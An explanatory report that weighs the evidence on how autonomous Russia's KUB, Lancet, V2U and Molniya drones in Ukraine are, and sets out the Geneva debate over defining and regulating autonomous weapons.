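# Russian military AI and autonomous drones in the war in Ukraine

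## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and did Russia use one in 2022?

Drones have become central to the war in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Some Russian drones carry software that does part of a pilot's work, which their makers market as artificial intelligence (AI). The four most often discussed are the KUB and the Lancet, both made by ZALA Aero, and the later V2U and Molniya. The KUB and the Lancet are loitering munitions, drones with a warhead that can circle over an area before diving onto a target and destroying themselves.

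Most of what outsiders know about these weapons comes from parties with a stake in the matter. Russian makers supply most of the claims about capability, while most of the technical evidence comes from Ukrainian examinations of wreckage, many of them by HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate. Weighing either requires first defining "autonomous", because people use the word both for a drone that holds its own course and for one that selects its own targets.

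### One attack, four tasks

Suppose a Russian unit wants to hit a Ukrainian truck parked beside a road some way behind the front. A crew launches a drone, the drone flies to the area, a person or software finds the truck and chooses it as the target, and the drone dives. Software can do any of these steps while people do the rest.

The simplest autonomous function is navigation. A person chooses a truck as the target, using coordinates from scouts, and the drone flies there by itself. It navigates by satellite signals or, where those fail, by matching its camera images against stored pictures of the ground. It strikes the coordinates even if the truck has driven away, because the software doesn't detect trucks.

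With target lock, a person still chooses the target, but by eye and much later. The operator watches the drone's video, spots the truck and marks it on the screen. Machine vision (software that finds or follows objects in camera images) then keeps the truck in the frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the truck pulls away or the radio link fails. Target lock matters most in the terminal phase, the last seconds of flight.

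Target recognition software identifies objects for the operator. It draws a box round a shape under the trees and labels it "truck", perhaps before the operator has noticed it. Ukrainian developers have extended the range of such software from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat, and to two in good conditions, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The operator still decides whether to attack, and may choose not to after noticing that the truck belongs to a farmer.

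In autonomous target selection, a drone chooses what to attack without a person confirming the choice or necessarily seeing the target. For example, a crew might set the drone to attack certain kinds of vehicle and send it to a stretch of road. The drone searches, finds two trucks and a bus, picks one and dives at it.

An attack with target lock and an attack with autonomous target selection look the same to a witness, because in both the drone dives without any command from the ground. Footage of the impact would not show which kind of attack it was either, and much of the argument over Russian drones involves this difficulty.

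Soldiers and lawyers say there is a "human in the loop" when a person must approve each attack. That is possible when software handles navigation, lock or recognition, but not when it selects targets autonomously. CSIS uses the phrase more loosely, for Ukrainian practice in which operators can override the software, though it reports that people still make the decisions to attack. The difference matters when the radio link fails, because a drone that needs approval cannot attack, while one that operators can only override will go ahead.

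### Jamming as a motive

Radio links fail constantly in Ukraine because both armies use electronic warfare, which means they jam or fake the radio and satellite signals that drones use for control and navigation. An ordinary attack drone sends video to its operator and receives steering commands back. A jammer drowns these signals in noise, so the operator's screen goes blank and the drone drifts or crashes. Jamming doesn't affect a drone that needs no signal. In CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* (2022), Gregory Allen predicted that Russia would want more autonomy in its drones as jammers spread and remote piloting grew harder.

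CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including guidance over the last stretch to the target, raised the share of successful Ukrainian drone strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. These figures are based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with companies that make such systems. Precision was modest, as users expected a hit within a "reasonable radius". The figures are evidence that autonomous navigation and locking onto a target are useful, but they do not show that letting a drone choose its own target adds any further benefit.

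Jamming still gives armies a reason to go beyond target lock. An operator has to see a truck before marking it, and can't do that if jamming starts before the drone is close enough for its camera to make the truck out. The army can then send the drone to coordinates and accept that the truck may have moved, or let software search for and choose the target.

It can also replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone and carries both the picture and the commands, so jamming has no effect on them. Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes Russian drones of this kind, which first struck the outskirts of Kharkiv in late February 2026. Their operators keep real-time control and can abort at any moment. Mako writes that Russian forces have nonetheless used them to deliberately hunt civilians, so a human in the loop does not guarantee a lawful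 attack.

### Definitions, and Russia's position on them

There is no binding international definition of an autonomous weapon, but the United States has one for its own forces. According to CSIS's summary of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. CSIS classes Israel's Harpy as an autonomous weapon, although it dates from the late 1980s, decades before modern machine learning. The Harpy can loiter for hours in search of radar emissions and attack their source. A heat-seeking Stinger missile does not meet the definition because a soldier chooses the target aircraft before firing.

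States have been working on their own wording in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The wording from the expert group's chair, quoted in *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026), covers weapons and linked components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by the human operating them. In September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its final report, the chair read clarifications into the record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Under these clarifications, a system is judged by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A system still falls within the characterization if officers specify only a category of targets and it works out which objects in that category to attack, but officers who pick out a particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves.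 In the road example, a human would be choosing the targets by specifying "those two trucks" but not by specifying "any truck along here".

The chair called this a working characterization. Turkey stated for the record that it could join the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, wants obligations. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), dated August, accepted the group's draft as a basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027 and asked for two additions:

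- a ban on autonomous weapons that people set off by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people;
- a rule confining all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

On the ban, the ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. For the rule on objects, it gives the example of a civilian bus that carried troops for a while but had returned to civilian use by the time of the strike. Similarly, a truck may be a lawful target while it hauls shells and a protected object the next morning, though its outline in a camera image is the same.

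Russia sees no need for new law on weapons that use AI. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that international humanitarian law already applies to them in full, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate said Russia had heard no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions and expected such weapons to reduce harm. The delegate called human control important but said states should decide its specific forms and methods for themselves.

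The Lieber Institute article lists forms of control that Russia accepts, including limits on target categories, area and time, as well as testing, operator training and a means of switching the weapon off. Russia argues that a commander can keep oversight through mission planning and the power to abort, without taking part in every engagement. A drone programmed to attack any truck on one road for half an hour could therefore be under human control as Russia understands it and still be an autonomous weapon as the Geneva chair described one. This means Russia could say that people remain in control whether or not a person chose a given target.

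Russia has backed this position by voting against a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2023 and again in 2024, as the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) records. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2025) called moving the discussion out of the Geneva expert group "counterproductive". The group decides by consensus, so any state can block a treaty there.

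At the review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but committed to no binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account of closed-door talks by a member of an advocacy group, reports that Russia had objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". The news site The Next Web also reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations, in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both ABC News and Løvold report that the United States, too, wanted fewer constraints.

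### The KUB in Kyiv

In March 2022, a few weeks into the invasion, photographs from Kyiv showed a KUB, a small loitering munition made by ZALA Aero. Press articles and analyses soon suggested that Russia might have used a "killer robot". ZALA Aero belongs to the Kalashnikov group, which is partly owned by the Russian state corporation Rostec.

The most prominent article, in WIRED, reported the maker's claim that the drone could identify targets using artificial intelligence, but said it was unclear whether the drone had done so in Ukraine. Other outlets repeated the story without this caveat, as Allen complained in the CSIS commentary. He then went back to the two Kalashnikov press releases behind the claim.

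One of them announced a ZALA Aero product named Artificial Intelligence Visual Identification. The announcement did not mention the KUB or any military use; Kalashnikov was selling the system to industry and agriculture. Allen thought it would be difficult to get from there to a weapon. Machine-learning software learns to recognise objects from large numbers of labelled pictures, which must resemble what the camera will see in use. Commercial customers can readily supply such pictures, but pictures of an enemy army are harder to get, especially in peacetime, when its vehicles seldom come within range of Russian sensors.

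The other release, from 2019, did concern the KUB. In it, Kalashnikov said that the operator could enter the target's coordinates by hand or they could come from the "payload targeting image", meaning the picture from the drone's camera. Readers took this to mean that the drone used AI. Allen pointed out that the phrase also fits many guided weapons without AI, and that a Rostec executive had called the KUB the Russian equivalent of the Israeli Orbiter 1K drone. The Orbiter's operators watch its video at a ground station and pick the target on the screen. If the KUB works the same way, a person selects the target and the drone only navigates and stays locked on to it.

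Allen's last argument was that if Kalashnikov had built neural-network-based autonomy into the KUB, it would almost certainly have advertised it. The company was promoting the KUB hard to Russian and foreign buyers and had bragged about its use in Ukraine. In earlier years it had also talked openly about wanting to build a "fully automated combat module" around neural networks.

This is an argument from silence, and an arms maker may have reasons to stay silent in wartime that it lacks in peacetime. It is still a fairly good argument, because Russian arms makers and officials tend to exaggerate what their weapons can do. Kalashnikov did claim that the Lancet could find and hit a target autonomously. Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, collected other cases in a 2023 analysis for the Network for Strategic Analysis. One was a Russian mine that its manufacturer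 said could tell soldiers from civilians, which experts thought very unlikely to be technically possible. When a company that makes such claims doesn't mention a feature, that is some evidence that the weapon lacks it. For the same reason, the claim would have proved little if Kalashnikov had made it.

Nadibaidze reached the same view of the KUB, finding that Russian sources credit it only with the ability to navigate to a target that a person has already selected. Allen thought it possible but doubtful that the drone had been upgraded before the invasion, and nobody had produced evidence of an upgrade. There is no good reason to think that the KUB in Kyiv chose its own target, although the available evidence does not rule it out.

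The photographs identified the model and placed it in Kyiv, but they could not show whether it had been used as an autonomous weapon. The drone looks the same whether someone typed in coordinates, marked an object on the video or left the choice to software, and a software update can change what it does without altering its appearance. A brochure presents what the maker wants buyers to believe about a model, so it does not establish what a particular drone did on a particular day.

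There was already a precedent in Libya, where, according to a 2021 UN report, Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions had attacked without needing a data link to their operators. Specialists were still arguing over what that implied when Nadibaidze wrote. A drone might attack without a data link because its operator had already locked it onto a target, or because it selected the target itself. To establish whether the operator or the drone chose the target, an investigator would need the drone's computer and software, and some record of what the operator did before the dive.

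## How autonomous is the Lancet?

There is far more evidence about the Lancet than about the KUB. Ukrainian forces have recovered its wreckage with the computers still inside. Russian units have published many videos of its attacks, some of which show the operator's screen, and an operator has described in an interview what the software does.

ZALA Aero unveiled the Lancet at a Moscow arms fair in 2019. It came in two sizes, with payloads of up to one and three kilograms, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Russia’s homegrown Lancet drone became so feared in Ukraine*. The drone has two sets of X-shaped wings and an electric motor, cruises at roughly 100 kilometres an hour and dives at up to 300. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, puts the price at $30,000 to $35,000, while CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* uses a common estimate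 of about $50,000.

The Lancet's range was originally about 40 kilometres. In autumn 2023 Lancets destroyed two Ukrainian combat jets at an airbase some 65 kilometres from the nearest Russian-held territory. ZALA (2026) claimed strikes at more than 100 kilometres in its February bulletin. Lenta.ru's *Дальний удар «Ланцета» по европейской IRIS-T оценили* (2026) reported that in September a Russian Telegram channel described a hit on an IRIS-T air-defence system at about 200 kilometres. Both claims are Russian, but Ukraine gave them some support when it identified a drone shot down over Kyiv in March 2026 as a Lancet.

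### How an attack works

Crews normally use a separate reconnaissance drone, such as an Orlan-10 or a SuperCam, to find targets for the Lancet. The reconnaissance drone flies over the area first and sends video to a ground control station, where people pick a target and work out its coordinates. They send the coordinates and selected images to the Lancet, either before launch or during its final approach. The crew launches the Lancet from a catapult, it flies to the area, and an operator watching its video guides it into the dive. CSIS concludes that the Lancet mostly carries out decisions made elsewhere.

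The reconnaissance drone often stays to help guide the Lancet. In *В ВС РФ рассказали о связке дронов ZALA и "Ланцет"* (Mironov, 2026), a senior Russian drone operator explained that a ZALA drone waits over the target and relays the radio signal to the Lancet. He said his crew had guided a Lancet practically to the ground. A weapon that chose its own targets would have much less need of this relay.

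Some of the target-recognition software is on the reconnaissance drone. Ruzic writes that ZALA's Z-16E can detect, identify and track objects automatically, and that a Z-16 supplied the coordinates when a Lancet destroyed a German-made Gepard anti-aircraft gun near Kharkiv in January 2026. So a strike can involve a good deal of AI even if the Lancet itself doesn't recognise the target.

### ZALA's claims of full autonomy

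ZALA made its boldest claim in July 2023, when Russian state television toured its factory in Izhevsk. The chief designer, Aleksandr Zakharov, presented a new model, Izdelie-53, and said the company had already tested it on the battlefield "in fully autonomous mode, without the involvement of humans". ZALA also said these drones could fly in swarms of up to several dozen, communicate with one another, and find, prioritise and attack targets on their own.

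The claimed capability would be autonomous target selection, but the television report offered little to support it. The report showed the drone's flight only as an animation, apart from a blurry shot of a launch.

On 21 October Russian Telegram channels posted what they called the first combat use of Izdelie-53. In the video a drone dives at a Czech-made Vampire rocket launcher while a box surrounds the vehicle and the words "Target locked" appear in Russian. The Kyiv Independent took this to imply that the drone had found and engaged the launcher autonomously. But the same box would appear if an operator had marked the launcher by hand, so the video is evidence only of target lock. Two weeks later HUR's spokesman, Andrii Yusov, said there was no evidence of mass use of Izdelie-53 and that nobody could verify the Russian claims. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war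 against Ukraine* also found no real confirmation of ZALA's 2023 claims outside promotional videos and Russian media.

Even the Lancet's target lock was unreliable. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, describes footage published in late January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. A simple tracker follows a patch of the picture without identifying what is in it. The picture changes quickly as the drone dives, so the lock can shift to something nearby.

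In February the journalist David Hambling noticed that the "Target locked" box had vanished from newly published videos, and suggested that Russia had switched the feature off. Samuel Bendett of CNA, an American research organisation, told Breaking Defense that he thought the analysis was accurate and that such technology needs a lot of testing (Freedberg 2024). The missing box is some evidence that the feature was switched off, but units could also have hidden the box before publishing the videos. In the same article, Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security called the Lancet's advertised autonomy unverified and said its use of AI was probably limited.

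### The display that named vehicles

Within weeks, new footage appeared in which the display showed the type of vehicle targeted, such as a 2S1 Gvozdika self-propelled gun or a Leopard 2 tank, rather than only that the drone had locked onto a target. SOFX, a military news site, took this as a sign of automated object identification that might help the drone select targets without direct human intervention. Best of AI's *Russian Kamikaze Drone Now Seems To Identify Its Own Targets* (2024), a summary of a Forbes article from 1 March, went further and said that Lancets could autonomously identify and attack targets.

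The labels are decent evidence of target recognition. Recognition would also make the lock more dependable, because software that can recognize a Leopard is less likely to lock onto rubble instead. But SOFX itself notes that scout drones still found the targets and crews directed the Lancet to them, so people had chosen the vehicle before any label appeared. A label would also be a poor basis for choosing targets, because both armies use the Gvozdika and identifying the gun correctly would not show which side it belonged to.

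### "Ira" and the naval drones

CSIS found a more direct account from a Lancet operator, who said in an interview that he could switch on an aid called "Ira" in the terminal phase. He said it "takes over and does the job", including against fast armoured vehicles. The operator has already picked the target by then, so Ira provides target lock.

CSIS found the name, spelled IRRA, in descriptions of ZALA's civilian drones. There the software runs on the drone's computer and searches live optical and thermal video for damage to energy infrastructure, fire hotspots or the edge of a flood. It marks what it finds on the picture, works out the coordinates and sends an alert to the ground. CSIS inferred that the Lancet used the same software. If so, civilian use could improve the software, and four years of war could supply the military training images that Gregory Allen had thought would be hard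 to get in peacetime. CSIS reports that ZALA appears to have retrained the Lancet's neural networks on larger and better data. This reportedly allows the Lancet to aim at weak points on particular vehicles, which would require it to recognize a vehicle as well as lock onto it.

ZALA has also credited Lancets with hitting Ukrainian naval drones, including the Magura V7, a fast boat reportedly armed with Sidewinder anti-aircraft missiles. CSIS thought the reported upgrades pointed towards "supervised autonomy", in which AI plays a decisive part once an attack has begun. But Ukrainian technical specialists who discussed the strike footage with CSIS thought the Lancet moved as if a human were flying it, in ways that would be hard to explain by an onboard algorithm. They saw no sign of even a target lock in the final approach. Their judgement is uncertain because it relies on the flight path in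 a single engagement, but nobody has offered better evidence that software made the hit.

### What HUR found in 2026

On 23 March 2026 HUR published details of the Lancet and of a smaller Russian munition, the Scalpel. An operator guides both in real time, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026). However, HUR found that Russia was trying to introduce "elements of autonomous targeting" in the Lancet with AI modules based on Nvidia's Jetson, a family of small computers for robotics and machine vision.

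Euromaidan Press' *GUR* translates the same phrase as "elements of autonomous guidance", which suggests steering towards a target, whereas "targeting" could include choosing one. The narrower reading, steering alone, fits better because HUR says in the same statement that an operator guides the drone.

The hardware was not new either, as Ukrainian authorities had displayed a Lancet with Nvidia electronics in March 2023. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* argues that the Jetson lets the drone seek and track specific objects autonomously. A Jetson can run such software, but it can also run a simple tracker, so finding one in the wreckage shows only what Russia could install. HUR's remark about the operator is more informative, because HUR published its findings to build support for sanctions and had good reason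 to make the Lancet sound advanced, yet it described a drone that people still steer.

### ZALA's own account

In June 2026 ZALA confirmed that the Lancet carries IRRA. It said the system marks potential targets, then locks on to one and follows it once the operator has confirmed it. If the radio link then fails, the Lancet can still complete the attack. Lenta.ru published this account in *Раскрыта способность «Ланцета» довести атаку до конца даже без участия человека* (2026), under a headline about the Lancet's ability to finish an attack without human participation. Balakirev's *Zala*, on the state news site Vesti, repeats that claim but omits the operator's confirmation, so readers could easily think that the Lancet chooses its targets.

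ZALA says the Lancet can recognize targets and lock onto them, with a human in the loop until the lock begins. If jamming cuts the link after that point, the operator can no longer call off the attack, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

ZALA's account deserves more weight than its 2023 boasts because the company claims less in it. ZALA still has a commercial interest, since it is selling the Lancet abroad and some foreign buyers may prefer to hear that a person confirms each target. The account matches a case that the Russian defence ministry publicised the same month. In Zvezda's *«Ланцет» уничтожил вражеский броневик при помощи ИИ в Харьковской области*, the operator follows a speeding armoured vehicle before the AI lock takes over for the hit.

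News from autumn 2026 mostly covers the same functions. According to Lenta.ru's *Удар «Ланцета» сочли неизбежным* (2026), ZALA said on 10 November that once IRRA locks on, the Lancet strikes within a metre of its aim point and is practically impossible to evade.

A day later the company presented "Arsenal", an onboard AI platform that it says fits all its drones. According to Lenta.ru's *Дроны ZALA ударят по цели без спутниковой навигации* (2026), Arsenal can search for, classify and track objects on its own, and navigate without satellites by day or night. It also shows the speed, size, direction and distance of moving objects on a screen, presumably for an operator. Searching for targets on board would bring the Lancet closer to selecting them, because software would do work that scout drones and ground crews do now. ZALA did not say that Arsenal decides what to attack, and there is no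 evidence yet that it has been used in combat.

No evidence so far shows a Lancet choosing its own target. Zakharov's 2023 statement remains the only direct claim that one has.

### The battlefield record

Lancets have done a great deal of damage without that ability. Ruzic cites open-source trackers that documented roughly 2,800 strikes up to mid-2024, and a Russian claim that 77.7 per cent hit their targets. LostArmour, a pro-Russian website that logs strikes, had counted 1,163 by the end of February 2024. Reaching 2,800 by midsummer would have taken about 400 strikes a month, but LostArmour's highest monthly count up to then was 285, in May 2024. The trackers may have counted differently, or the larger total may be too high.

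"Hit" also covers different results. LostArmour listed 31 per cent of the strikes it had counted by February 2024 as destroying the target and 53 per cent as damaging it.

These records rely heavily on videos that Russian units choose to publish. Crews have little reason to post flights that ended in a net or were lost to jamming, so the true success rate is probably lower than the published one. Even videos that show an impact can mislead. Forbes' *Spiking The Guns* (2024) reports that RUSI, a British defence think tank, found several cases in which Lancet hits had failed to damage artillery. One Ukrainian officer had seen his gun "destroyed" online several times, though it was still working. Ukrainian crews put wire netting round their howitzers because a warhead that goes off against the net usually does much less harm than a direct hit.

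A high hit rate would not show how autonomous the Lancet is, because it depends on the scout drone, the ground crew and the operator as well as the software. An air-defence soldier told the Kyiv Independent that the Lancet "sees the silhouette from far away" even when equipment is hidden in bushes, but ISW found that the combat footage did not show Lancets going after camouflaged targets. Both may be right if a scout drone or an operator had spotted the hidden equipment first.

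### The cheaper Molniya

By 2025 Russia was using the Molniya-2, a much simpler drone, in far greater numbers than the Lancet. CSIS reports about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancet launches. The Molniya is made of foam and plywood, and its basic version initially cost around $300, while CSIS puts the cost of a Lancet at $50,000. Like the Lancet, the Molniya can hold a lock on a target that an operator has marked.

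The $300 figure somewhat understates the Molniya's cost, since the Molniya-2 has a second engine and versions with better optics and a satellite link cost about $5,000. But even if all 2,200 had cost $5,000, the total would have been $11 million, compared with $20 million for the 400 Lancets at CSIS's price or $12 million to $14 million at Ruzic's. Without comparable hit rates, these launch costs don't show which drone destroys more for the money, but they do show that Russia can put target lock on a drone cheap enough to launch by the thousand.

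## Has Russia used drones that choose their own targets?

In June 2025 ISW called promises of an immediate AI drone revolution premature, finding that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale and that drones with machine vision still relied on people to tell targets apart. But the same assessment described a Russian drone that reportedly detected, classified and selected targets by itself, with no operator approving the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these a day, in test groups of two to six. ISW therefore left open whether Russia had started to try autonomous target selection.

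Later evidence makes it likely that Russia has used drones that choose their own targets. Most of it concerns the V2U, which matches the drone ISW described, and a modified Molniya that Ukrainian investigators blame for three deaths in July 2026.

### The V2U loses its modem

The V2U is a small propeller-driven loitering munition with a warhead of about three kilograms. HUR first spotted it at a public event in Kazan in September 2024, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), and its first known combat use came in February 2025 in Ukraine's Sumy region. It is unclear which company developed it. The boldest claims about the V2U's autonomy come from the Ukrainian side, whereas those about the Lancet came from its maker.

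HUR published its findings on 9 June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes HUR's description of the drone's key feature, the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". HUR's interest in sanctions is again a reason to be cautious about its claim, though it did not describe the Lancet this way.

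In mid-2025, a person could still have been choosing the V2U's targets. The drones HUR examined carried a mobile-network modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, and an operator could use that link to fly the drone by watching its camera feed. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* also describes the link as two-way.

CSIS reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, while those intercepted in October and November had neither a modem nor any other means of outside communication. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" who inspects recovered drones, also reported at least three V2Us without modems, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. Once a drone with no outside communication is launched, nobody can mark a target on its video or call off its attack.

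A drone's software is better evidence that it chooses its own targets than a missing modem is, because a drone that simply flies to stored coordinates doesn't need a modem either. CSIS found that the V2U carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer, which reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used neural network that finds objects in pictures. This software would be of little use to a drone that only had to reach a set of coordinates, and these drones have no operator in flight who could use it to spot targets. Its most likely purpose is to let the drone find something to hit.

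CSIS also describes a reconnaissance version of the V2U, which carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute. Such a drone could operate without a modem and never attack anything, and CSIS doesn't specify how many of the drones without modems were armed. But Beskrestnov said the new version attacks targets autonomously.

It is harder to establish what the V2U would attack. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that software can recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers fairly easily because they look unlike anything else near the front. But both armies rely on civilian vehicles for much of their transport, and Calibre Defence could not tell what Russia had trained the drone to engage. CSIS thinks the V2U picks out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion, without really classifying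 them. If so, it could not distinguish a van carrying soldiers from one carrying parcels. YOLOv5 normally does classify objects, but identifying a vehicle as a van would not show what it was carrying.

CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat. But in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia researcher at ISW, said after those finds that "the automatic decision-making component is still missing". A developer who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard told the same outlet that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. Such limited use would explain why someone surveying the whole front sees almost no autonomy while someone examining recovered V2Us finds it. On the V2U itself, CSIS has the better case because it relies on what the drones contained,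 though that evidence supports little more than "likely".

### Seven drones over a village market

CSIS's main example from combat is an attack in May 2025. In its account, seven V2Us detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their planned mission, formed a circle and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as a sign that the drones chose their own targets and made decisions as a group.

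The account came from Beskrestnov. Long War Journal reports that the attack was in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, where the drones had apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market. Long War Journal notes that this assumes the drones identified the targets themselves. If they did, either the software could not reliably tell civilian from military targets, or Russia had programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets. Calibre Defence calls the attack an attempted strike, and neither outlet mentions casualties.

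The May date weakens the case that the drones chose their own targets. V2Us recovered in June and July still had modems, so an operator could have seen the vehicles on video and sent the drones down. Seven drones would be a lot for one person to fly, but several operators could have shared the work.

It is also unclear how anyone knew that the drones had left their planned mission. People in the village could see them circle and dive, but the attack would have looked the same if Russian planners had picked the market in advance. To know the plan, somebody would have had to recover it from a drone's memory or intercept it, and CSIS mentions neither.

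Beskrestnov said that the drones recognised one another by colours painted on their wings. CSIS calls this idea inferential but consistent with reports that six or seven V2Us fly in formation, take evasive action when air defences hit one of them, and then regroup. Long War Journal suggested that the drones might instead communicate over the mobile network or Wi-Fi, and Calibre Defence mentions markings on only one of the seven. Even if V2Us keep formation by sight, they could be flying together towards a target that a person had chosen.

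### The Molniya without an antenna

The standard Molniya has only target lock. According to CSIS, once an operator has marked an object, the software follows it by its contrast and movement, without recognising it as a tank or a truck.

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that no person had picked the drone's final target. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this Molniya and of others that had struck the city.

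Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orins inside the drones, and the one from the Zaporizhzhia attack was not encrypted, so they could examine the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course and code that, they said, showed what kinds of target it could recognise and attack.

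The missing antennas and the radio silence make it very unlikely that anyone was steering the drone. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable would also emit no radio signals, but it carries a spool, and Meduza mentions no spool in the wreckage. The terrain images are evidence of autonomous navigation, which a drone without a radio link would need even to fly to fixed coordinates. Only the code is direct evidence about whether the drone chose its own target. If the investigators read it correctly, the drone was programmed to look for certain kinds of object and could not get a person's approval before diving at one.

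In their reconstruction, people chose the petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there, where its software was meant to choose a target, probably propane tanks. The drone never reached the station. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and detonated near people sheltering below.

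The software therefore had only a narrow choice to make. One could argue that people had already selected the target, the petrol station, and that the drone was only working out where to aim. The Geneva chair distinguished between picking out particular targets and specifying only a category. This case has something of both, because people picked the site and left the software to pick an object of a certain type within it. It still counts as autonomous target selection, since nobody confirmed which object the drone would dive at, but it involves much less autonomy than sending a drone to search a city for something to attack.

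In the same June 2025 assessment, ISW had suggested that the first AI drones might handle only specific tasks, such as striking certain types of target, like armoured equipment or aircraft. Propane tanks at a petrol station are probably easier targets, because they don't move and aren't camouflaged. Targets at the front are harder, and an officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests Ukrainian AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot.

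The three people died because the drone flew into a building, not because software mistook them for a target. A drone heading for fixed coordinates with the same poor obstacle avoidance might have hit the building too. The lack of an operator still mattered, because a pilot watching the video might have steered round it. People, rather than the software, decided to send an armed drone at a petrol station in a city.

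### How strong is the case?

The investigators were Ukrainian, and Ukraine has an interest in showing that Russia uses such weapons and that they contain Western chips. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, as Meduza notes. Nvidia looked at photographs of the recovered hardware and confirmed that they showed its Jetson Orin, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Nvidia's confirmation covers only the hardware, so the analysis of the code still depends on the Ukrainian experts.

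The fatal drone was probably the same type as the ones the reporters saw. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and the drones came in waves. Ukrainian specialists had also found similar wreckage, with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna, before 6 July, so they did not come up with the idea of autonomous drones to explain the deaths. Even so, an independent examination of the module from the fatal drone would be much better evidence than a resemblance. Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports any response from Russia.

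Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using an autonomous system. Ruberry (2026) writes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first people Russia has killed without a human in the loop.

This seems to conflict with CSIS's own study of Russian drones, whose text runs only to March 2026. It says that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Both statements can be true if "documented" means that investigators have linked named victims to a drone they believe was choosing its own target. The study names no victims and gives no number of dead, and casualties include the wounded. V2Us still had modems at the time of the attack it describes, in Velykyi Burluk, so any deaths there would have been hard to attribute to an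 autonomous choice. Drones choosing their own targets may also have killed people earlier without anyone tracing the deaths to them.

Anna Nadibaidze, who in 2023 had found no sign that the KUB selected its own targets, discussed the strike in a November 2026 podcast. According to the summary in Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026), she thinks that calling the drone a "killer robot" misses what matters about the attack, and that Russia still trails Ukraine in military AI but is no less of a threat. Bondar's statement mostly addresses a different question, what happened on 6 July, so one can accept it and still agree with Nadibaidze. The investigators' account supports her objection to the "killer robot" label, since the foam-and-plywood drone had a preset destination and could not get past an apartment block.

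Former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says Ukraine is running its own tests in Russian-annexed Crimea of AI systems that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from them.

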